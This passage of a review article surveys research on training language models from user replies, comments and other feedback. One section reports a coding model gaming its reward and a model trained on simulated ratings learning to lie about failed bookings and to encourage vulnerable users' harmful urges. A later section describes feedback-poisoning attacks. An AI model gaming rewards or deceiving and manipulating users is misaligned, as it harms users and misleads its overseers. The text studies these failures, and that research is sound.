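Training adds the two losses with equal weight. The system needs both because scores are available more often, but hints contain more information. If the judge can score all of ten replies but finds a correction in only three, a system that uses only hints will learn nothing from the other seven. One that uses only scores will learn from all ten, but without using the content of the three corrections.

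Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users played by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed marking, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated these preferences in their first message. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row, so lower is better. Mem0 and Cognee are tools that store information about the user without changing the model.

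| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals worked better than using either alone. But when each user had a separate model, training was no faster than keeping notes. The preferences were also easy to detect. The teaching assistant, for instance, rejected any marking shorter than 100 tokens.

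Poor hints can cancel out the benefit. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system chooses the one that best preserves the model's own likely next words, because a hint that pulls the model far from its usual behaviour makes training unstable. In a test with a larger model, training took 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way, 16.1 with hints chosen at random, and 15.8 with scores alone.

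### What if the model doesn't understand the comment?

Self-distillation assumes that a model does better once it has read the feedback, and there is good evidence that it often does. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that critiques led to correct revisions on some training questions that reward-trained models had failed on all four attempts. Even critiques that only indicated whether the answer was right sometimes helped.

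A model can learn from feedback even when it doesn't understand it well enough to fix the answer immediately. Hübotter and colleagues took a set of very hard programming problems and trained a model on each one separately. The model almost never solved a problem immediately after reading the feedback, but repeated rounds of self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of cases within 2,750 attempts. Sampling new answers without any feedback succeeded in 41.5% of cases, and keeping the feedback in a long conversation succeeded in 35.6%. Apparently the model could make progress by recognising only some of what was wrong.

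Weaker models benefit less from self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues found that its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO. Mixing the two methods helped a very small model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller Qwen model's decline on hard prompts after training on user replies may have a similar cause.

Feedback can also have too little detail to interpret. An error message shows that a program failed but often doesn't show which decision caused the failure. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model explain each failure in words and keep a list of reusable lessons, which the teacher received alongside the raw feedback. On a task that involved writing programs in a specialised language, average accuracy was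 35.8%, compared with 0.57% for standard self-distillation. The full method also saved successful programs, so the explanations don't account for all of the improvement. On a financial labelling task, though, explanations and lessons without any saved successes did better with one attempt per problem than standard self-distillation did with eight.

The wording of feedback also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared two kinds of feedback on a model's maths answers, a complete reference solution and a step-by-step critique of the model's own solution that repeated the correct steps and fixed the wrong ones. The critiques led to 35.8% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for the reference solutions. A teacher that has seen a reference solution is biased towards its wording, so it penalises correct steps that the student phrased differently.

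Even "This step is correct" had this effect when the critique didn't repeat the step. The teacher assigned lower probabilities to the student's words, and training made the student less likely to produce reasoning that the critic had approved. Ordinary comments could cause the same problem, since they seldom repeat the parts of an answer that were fine. The accuracy figures come from only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best training checkpoint using those same problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

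*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that self-distillation on already correct answers can make training collapse. Its method therefore reinforces correct answers directly and uses feedback only on incorrect ones.

Even a teacher that uses its extra information well may not pass the benefit on to the student. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) trained a student model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The teacher saw a successful attempt at the same question and gave better answers than the student, but the student's improvement didn't last. The student fell into standard patterns of reasoning and searching that barely depended on the question, so it could learn little from the teacher's word probabilities. Using a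 slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher eventually helped, after an initial dip.

Models can also learn to understand feedback better during training. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to learn from the results of its actions (self-distillation) and to predict those results (feedback prediction). With Qwen3-8B, this combination beat Hübotter and colleagues' method by 6.4 percentage points on customer-service tasks and 10.7 points on tasks that involved operating apps through code. Each kind of training made the other work better. The feedback came from the environment, in forms such as tool outputs, and it isn't known whether learning to predict people's comments would help as much.

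### What if the comment is wrong?

The log ratio measures how much a comment changes the model's probabilities, whether or not the comment is right. Suppose a model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the comment barely changes the probability of "Canberra", the log ratio is close to zero and training changes little. If the comment lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.40, the log ratio is −0.86, and training makes the correct answer less likely for everyone who uses the model.

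A sycophantic model may therefore learn its users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude 1.3 tended to give in when users questioned its answers, which would be a serious problem for this kind of training. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found similar behaviour in a chemistry model at three stages of its training. The researchers told the model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers but fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 9 percentage points, with the largest drop after preference optimisation. The test didn't train the model on these comments, but it suggests what self-distillation might teach it.

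Critics can make honest mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Byeon and colleagues in which tutors that were relatively weak in a subject were more likely to turn a correct attempt into a wrong one. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), one task required answers that followed a base-9 convention. GPT-5 mini, the intended critic, struggled to accept the convention, and early runs gained little accuracy.

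Song and colleagues' method of training on second attempts is partly protected against bad critiques because a separate reward checks the revised answer. If a false critique leads to a wrong revision, that revision gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Learning directly from user replies has no such check, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell helpful feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. OpenClaw-RL's judge could in principle reject a false correction, but its task is to decide whether a reply contains a useful hint. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading feedback could still poison the model.

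## Do ordinary users' replies make models better or worse?

Language models wrote many of the comments in the experiments described so far, and their comments stay on topic and focus on getting the answer right. Real users change their minds, have tastes of their own and sometimes want things a model shouldn't provide. Training on their replies has improved models in several tests, but usually after developers discarded much of the data. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from what users wrote.

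### What people write back

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. In 26.5%, users tried a request again with feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?", and in 4.8% they repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.25% were praise.

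ChatGPT's users asked for something better about 21 times as often as they gave praise. The people who trained agents to play Tetris and Mountain Car mostly gave praise, but they had been asked to teach. ChatGPT's users wanted an answer and had little reason to write again once they had it. Feedback is also more common in conversations that are going badly. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were renewed attempts with feedback.

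These percentages depend on a model's limited ability to recognise feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback. By their count, 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations had feedback in the user's second message. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since Jin and colleagues counted a substantially reworded request as a new request.

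### How Meta trained on the replies

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two methods. In one, user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer in light of the user's reply. The revision and the original then become a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen answer. The reply thus produces an ordinary preference label, but it also shapes the chosen answer.

User-based rewards are used for requests that got no useful reply from the user. The model generates 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scores them using a profile of the user that a language model wrote from her past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

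Both methods then use direct preference optimisation, with the profile p added to the conversation x. If y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one and π₀ the original model, training raises

$$\ln \sigma\!\left(c\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and c controls how sharply the model responds to each pair. The profile is part of the input, so the model can learn that one user wants statistics without giving statistics to everyone.

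The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the first test, OpenAI's o3 compared how well the model's answers and ChatGPT's original answers would suit the particular user.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
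| Rewards without a profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards with a profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement didn't need the users' feedback. Rewriting answers without seeing the reply accounted for about 14 of the 19.5 points gained in the first test, and on AlpacaEval the reply made almost no difference. Ten people also compared answers from untrained Llama with answers from the two models trained by what Jin and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They preferred the RLHI models 73% and 74% of the time. They didn't compare these models with the versions trained without replies or profiles, so their preferences don't measure what the feedback added.

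The users' replies also didn't quite match the answers before them. Users had been reacting to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its answers with new ones that Llama wrote to fit the surrounding conversation. A complaint could therefore be about a fault that the new answer didn't have.

Filtering mattered most. The researchers kept a rewrite only if the reward model scored it above the original, and also removed low-quality examples. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation with these filters, but only 2.5 without them. Much of the gain therefore came from using the reward model to select rewrites.

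Jin and colleagues also report an experiment with simulated users, in which average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems in which human annotators had marked the wrong steps, and had the simulated users write comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model then revised its solution. Accuracy also improved on science questions, so pointing out where an error is can help even without a correction, though real users may not know which step is wrong.

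### Does it help to use what the complaint says?

Liu and colleagues tested this directly. They collected answers that users had complained about from WildChat and from LMSYS, where people were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. They then had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than most of the models that wrote the original answers, write new ones. In one version it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the first answer and the complaint. Finally, they trained two small models to imitate the new answers.

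The table gives the scores after training, first without and then with the complaint. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
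| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions but hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants. A model trained on answers to complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

Praise was no safer as a training signal. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. Training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones had mixed results. With LMSYS data, it lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. The reliability of praise seems to depend on who gives it. Praised prompts were the lowest in quality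 in LMSYS, where many came from people trying to break the model's safety rules, but the highest in quality in WildChat.

### Was the judge at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback looks unhelpful because the models that grade the answers don't detect what it fixed. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, with and without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint. Including the complaint raised the fix rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

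Yet when the same judge compared the two revisions side by side, it tended to prefer the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The rest were ties or wins for the other revision.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain. When people checked 63 of the judge's verdicts on fixes, their agreement with it was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The verdicts are also somewhat biased towards the informed revisions, because a model that has read a complaint can address it without improving the answer overall. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had no human verdicts on which revision was better, since the answers were too long and specialised for people to compare reliably.

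Still, wrong verdicts alone would have to be very common to explain the 34%. A perfect judge would choose the informed revision whenever it was the only one that fixed the problem, so at least two-thirds of those verdicts would have to be wrong. The informed revisions may also have fixed the problem but been worse in other ways.

The better evidence comes from errors that the researchers planted. They took 500 answers to difficult prompts, had a model insert four kinds of error, such as reversing a condition in a program, and simulated the user's complaint. Human checks here agreed well with the judge on which errors had been fixed (kappa 0.81). The judge almost always preferred the original answer to the corrupted one, so it could detect the error when little else differed. But when Gemini's revision written with feedback had fixed the error and the one written without feedback had not,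 the judge chose the fixed version only 55% of the time. Revisions written without feedback made more changes to style, which seem to have skewed the judge's choices.

Another test suggests that models overlook errors they can't fix on their own. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the correct one 88% of the time on problems it could solve unaided, but 72% of the time on problems it could solve only with feedback. If this holds generally, automatic evaluation will undervalue feedback on the problems where a model has the most to learn from it.

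Because the errors were planted, the researchers could also vary how much the user said. Without feedback, Qwen fixed 49% of a sample of errors. It fixed 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it.

This doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training a model. A reply can improve the answer it refers to, but training on that reply can still make the model worse for other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used only feedback that a model classified as applying to everyone who asks the same question, which was 47.9% of the feedback they found. Liu and colleagues didn't filter complaints this way. That difference could explain much of the dispute, and it fits the large effect of filtering in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has rerun Liu and colleagues'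 training with the filter.

### Products that learn from their users

Companies with live products can partly avoid unreliable judges by measuring what users do. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an early case at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept.

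Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits code on request. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. This cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is on-policy.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that programmers left in place. When the model suggests code, the system records the text before and after the cursor and waits until the programmer moves on. Another model then trims whatever is between those two pieces of text to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and the system treats the result as the right answer. Programmers therefore correct the model in the course of their ordinary work.

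In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at the Chinese retailer JD.com. They first used reinforcement learning to make it give a higher rank to the item a customer eventually bought, then applied self-distillation to customers' replies, such as a demand for same-day delivery. *TellOnce* (2026) instead stores past corrections in a coding agent's memory.

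| System | Who gave the feedback? | How was it tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Real users | A/B test on real users | Edits kept: +2.28%; dissatisfied replies: −3.13% |
| Tencent's code completion | Real users | Before and after, on real users | Suggestions accepted: 25.7% → 35.7% |
| JD.com's shopping agent | Real users | Offline, on logged conversations | Bought item ranked first: 27% → 42%; complaints resolved: 55% → 60% |
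| *TellOnce* | Simulated users | Simulated users, 49 new tasks | First attempt: 36.4 → 38.2 and 37.0 → 38.6 with two models |

Composer's gains are the smallest of those from real users but the best supported, because an A/B test gives different versions to different users at the same time. Tencent's figures cover five months in which the team kept improving its data pipeline, and Dong and colleagues don't report a randomised comparison. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making only safe suggestions. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the model's share of all code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Acceptance rose by a similar amount among users outside the company, from 25.0% to 37.6%.

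In the JD.com experiment, training on purchases alone produced most of the improvement in ranking but raised the share of resolved complaints only to 57%. Training on replies alone raised that share to 60% but barely changed the ranking. However, a language model decided whether each complaint had been resolved, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found this kind of judgement unreliable on real conversations.

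### Gaming the reward, and the user

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer then began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Earlier experiments had rewarded models for asking more questions, but here the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch, since people who need working code will complain.

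That protection fails when users like what the model is doing to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model had been trained for safety and gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the urges.

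The model learned to do this selectively. Suppose 2% of users reward encouragement, 98% reward good advice, and each gives one point for an answer they like. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 points per user, while giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns 1.00 by giving each group what it rewards. That is only 0.02 more than giving everyone good advice, but in the experiments the model learned to treat the groups differently even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, and it continued to behave well with the others.

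Live feedback carries a greater risk than ordinary preference labels that a model will learn to exploit the weaknesses of the person judging it, because the model can adapt to a user while talking to her. It usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
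- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the problem. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at recognising.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. A developer would need to inspect the model's conversations with the kinds of users who appeared in its training.

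The study's main weakness is that a language model played the users, partly from descriptions that hinted at how gullible they were. The trained model still learned to target gullible users when those hints were removed. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer was correct. The withdrawn GPT-4o update may be a milder case from a real product. None of this shows how often real users would reward serious manipulation.

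### Deliberate poisoning

Some people may give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user, able only to write prompts and rate answers, could change how a model behaved for everyone. The user could make the model treat invented things as real, produce fake financial news and write insecure code. General test scores stayed about the same, so routine checks wouldn't have revealed the attack.

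In these experiments, whether bad ratings changed the model depended mainly on their number rather than their share of the total. Honest ratings are spread across thousands of unrelated topics, so they do little to cancel bad ratings that consistently push the model in one direction on a single topic.

The attack was much weaker under realistic conditions. It worked well when the model chose between two given answers, but when the model wrote its own, the false facts seldom appeared unless there were very many bad ratings. Insecure code, however, appeared in most of the model's solutions. All the training used small open models, and a commercial developer may have protections that the researchers couldn't test.

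Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing and cleaning of feedback but don't test any defence. Limiting how many ratings one account can contribute is an obvious step, though an attacker could open more accounts. Dong and colleagues remove malicious patterns from Tencent's data before training, but they don't report how many they miss.

### One person's taste

An honest reply can also mislead a model. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction suits her, but a model trained on it without information about who she is may start giving vegan recipes to everyone.

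Users' tastes differ widely. Jin and colleagues had a model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% wanted full, informative answers while 36% wanted concise ones. Training on what most users say would poorly serve the users who want concise answers.

One remedy is to discard personal feedback, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter does. A human checker agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions. Filtering removes about half the data, however, and the model learns nothing about individual users. Using feedback from many users also helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten, with roughly the same amount of data.

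The other remedy is to keep the feedback and tell the model who gave it. Rewards based on a user's profile raised the win rate for personalisation to 61.0%, compared with 52.7% for rewards that ignored the user. Giving the rewrite-trained model a profile when it answered raised its rate from 54.6% to 62.5%, though it followed instructions slightly less well. But a model can also use a profile to work out which users it can flatter or manipulate. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful personalisation can look like a hidden backdoor, since the bad behaviour appears only for certain people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile made finished models more sycophantic, which suggests that the risk exists even without further training.

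### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers' code, mostly without thinking of it as training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on such conversations could leak them, but they don't measure how often this happens.

The usual way to protect users' privacy is to remove identifying details. Zhang and colleagues anonymised JD.com's logs, and Dong and colleagues filter out passwords and personal information. Neither group reports how much private material remained or whether the trained model could reproduce it. Removing names also does little to protect a company whose code is itself secret. Dong and colleagues see access to such unpublished work as one of their method's main attractions.

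Better personalisation makes privacy harder to protect. A profile condenses what someone revealed over months of conversations into a few sentences, and Jin and colleagues leave protecting it to future work. If a company kept each user's corrections in a separate memory, it could at least delete them on request, which is much harder once they have changed the weights of a shared model.

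## Which kind of feedback is worth its cost?

A comment or a demonstration usually gives a learner more information than a preference label, but it can take longer to produce, and some people can't produce one at all. The important measure in practice is how much the learner improves for each minute of a person's time. Experiments often count pieces of feedback instead, and many use simulated people, who don't get tired.

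### Equal amounts of six kinds

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, which included running and swimming robots, driving and a robot-arm task. Four kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 items, then trained an agent on the model's scores.

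Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best on the swimming task. When the researchers added errors of roughly equal size to all the feedback, descriptions were affected least, while reward models trained on ratings or ordinary comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections. A reward model's agreement with the true reward was also a poor predictor of its agent's performance.

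These results don't show which feedback people should give. If a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes ten seconds, 10,000 demonstrations take 167 hours and 10,000 comparisons take 28 hours. The simulated descriptions also included the average true reward of each group, which no person could state so exactly. Demonstrations were at a disadvantage because the reward model learned only that each one was better than a random movement, which discards most of the information a demonstration gives about the alternatives.

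With fewer items, ordinary comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. But the smaller sets were random samples of the full ones, which may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions.

### What people manage in a few minutes

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) measured the time people spent giving two kinds of feedback. Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. With one method they chose between two movements, and with the other they watched one movement and typed a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

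To learn from a comment, the system represents each movement as a point φ in an abstract space and each comment as a direction ψ. It assumes that the movement she wants lies at φ + ψ, and it trains the reward model r as if she had compared the two:

$$P(\text{improved} \succ \text{original}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\phi+\psi) - r(\phi))}}$$

The reward model also learns from the comments the person giving feedback didn't make: it learns to prefer φ + ψ, the point her actual comment leads to, over the points the other comments would have led to. One comment therefore produces several comparisons, and she has to watch only one movement.

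Each person answered 20 queries with each method. Comments took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, and people gave the language method 23.9% higher scores in a survey. They also rated the movements it chose more highly over the course of training. Nine of the ten people found comments time-efficient, while only one said this of comparisons. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

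The researchers tested a weak version of the comparison method, in which the system picked the pairs at random. The language method needed training beforehand on 321 recorded movements and nearly 500 sentences about speed, the pan and the spoon, and it can't yet handle comments about objects missing from that data. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes the language method, which he helped develop, as almost twice as fast as comparisons. Since the time per query fell by only 11.3%, most of that advantage would have to come from needing fewer queries.

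People can also save time by judging many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that sorts clips into groups of similar behaviour and lets people choose which two groups to compare. If a person prefers one group of eight clips to another, the system turns her answer into eight preference labels.

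Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes with this group interface and 21 with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more labels with groups, and 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Robots trained on the group labels earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but with so few participants this difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants also found the group interface harder to use and more mentally demanding.

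The number of labels overstates the benefit, because eight labels from one decision are largely redundant. In simulations that gave every method the same number of labels, groups chosen by the system led to worse robots than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated person did better, but that person knew the true rewards and used them to choose a good spread of groups. The paper's headline improvement of 69% comes from the same kind of simulated person, without holding the number of labels equal.

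The burden of comparisons is clearest for people who have difficulty using their hands or tire easily. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a kitchen robot and asked for their views on its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
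| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparing every pair of settings | 30 min (time limit) | No, about 41 of 153 |

At 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Not every pair would need to be compared, but even a tenth of them would take about 11 minutes. Participants also rated commenting as less tiring than comparing on every part of a standard workload survey.

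The questionnaire was quicker still. It works well when engineers already know which few settings matter, though they have to write a new one for each new ability of the robot. Comments scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who had just finished the comparisons. They didn't compare the robot behaviours the three methods produced, so the study measures the burden on participants but not how well each method captures what participants want.

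### Information per minute

In the earlier three-feature example, a demonstration by a fairly reliable person gave about 1.4 bits and a simple comparison gave about 0.5. Which is the better choice depends on how long each one takes, as the table shows.

| Time for a demonstration | Time for a comparison | Demonstrations, bits per minute | Comparisons, bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 10 s | 1.4 | 3.0 |
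| 20 s | 10 s | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 60 s | 44 s | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Demonstrations are the better choice if they take less than about three times as long as comparisons. In the last row, comparisons are as slow as they were for the participants with paralysis, but many of those participants couldn't have given a good demonstration. A clumsy demonstration gives only 0.19 bits, so at these speeds comparisons would still be better for someone who can judge the robot but can't steer it.

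These rates apply only at the start, because later answers partly repeat the information in earlier ones. If six comparisons cover each of the three features twice, they give about 2.1 bits in a minute instead of 3.0.

A learner can slow this decline by choosing its questions well. Bıyık describes a method that picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preferences})$$

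H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the robot's prediction of her answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if her preferences were known.

Suppose one answer has made the robot 88% sure that she wants the detour around the laptop, but it has no information about what speed she prefers. Asking about the laptop again would gain 0.74 − 0.53 = 0.21 bits, while asking about speed would gain 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits, so the robot should ask about speed. It should not show her two almost identical clips. It couldn't predict her answer, but she would be guessing too, so the gain would be 1 − 1 = 0.

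Bıyık reports that choosing questions to maximise the information gained from each one made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier ways of choosing them. The method doesn't account for time, but dividing each question's information gain by the expected time would let a robot decide whether to request a comparison, a comment or a demonstration. That time would have to include the wait while the robot computes which question to ask, which Bıyık and colleagues reduce by selecting questions in batches.

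*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to comments. The robot chooses which movement to show, and the person decides what to say about it. In simulations, the robot learned faster this way than by showing random movements. With ten people, survey scores rose by 8.31%, but the improvement in how they rated the robot's movements wasn't statistically significant. The robot had only 32 movements to choose from and each person saw 20 with each method, so random selection would have shown them many of the same ones.

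### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

An AI system can also learn from several kinds of feedback in turn. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on Atari games in 2018. Bıyık and colleagues combined them with robots in 2022, using demonstrations to form an initial estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it.

In the three-feature example, one demonstration makes the robot 68% sure of the person's exact preferences. If she then answers one comparison about each feature and every answer agrees with the demonstration, its confidence rises to 95%. Six comparisons with consistent answers would also bring it to 95%, and at ten seconds each they would be quicker. But the example assumes that the robot can already produce all eight paths. A real robot that has learned nothing may only fall over, and comparing two falls teaches it very little. A demonstration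 can help it make attempts that are different enough for comparisons to be useful.

Combining all kinds of feedback at once is less reliable. Metz and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models trained on all six kinds. On one running task, the resulting agent matched the best single kind, but on a walking task it only matched the average of the six or did slightly worse. In a smaller experiment on an earlier version of the running task, every pair that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in that experiment, and including them lowered the results.

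Simple averaging gives a bad reward model as much influence as a good one. Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to models whose predictions were more uncertain, but this still failed on some tasks, possibly because the models' confidence did not reliably predict their accuracy. Estimating a separate β for each kind of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues did, addresses the problem more directly.

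### How far one judgement goes

A reward model can use a limited number of judgements to score much more behaviour. In Metz and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 items of feedback trained a reward model that then scored about a million steps of an agent's practice, or 100 steps per item. All six kinds of feedback had this advantage, though it is often presented as an advantage of preference labels, because it comes from fitting a reward model. A correction used only as an example to imitate doesn't have it. As with InstructGPT, the scores are reliable only for behaviour similar to what people judged.

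The main strength of comparisons is that people can judge things they can't do. Kompatscher and colleagues taught the one-legged robot a double backflip with 1,032 labels, which took 34 minutes to collect through their group interface. Demonstrating that movement with a joystick would be very hard.

Long pieces of work can be too difficult even to judge. Someone who wants a website may not be able to write a professional specification or check one. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses these answers to revise the remaining questions, then writes the specification.

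They tested this on 37 website projects, with a language model playing the user. The table shows the share of the user's intended requirements that the final document met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

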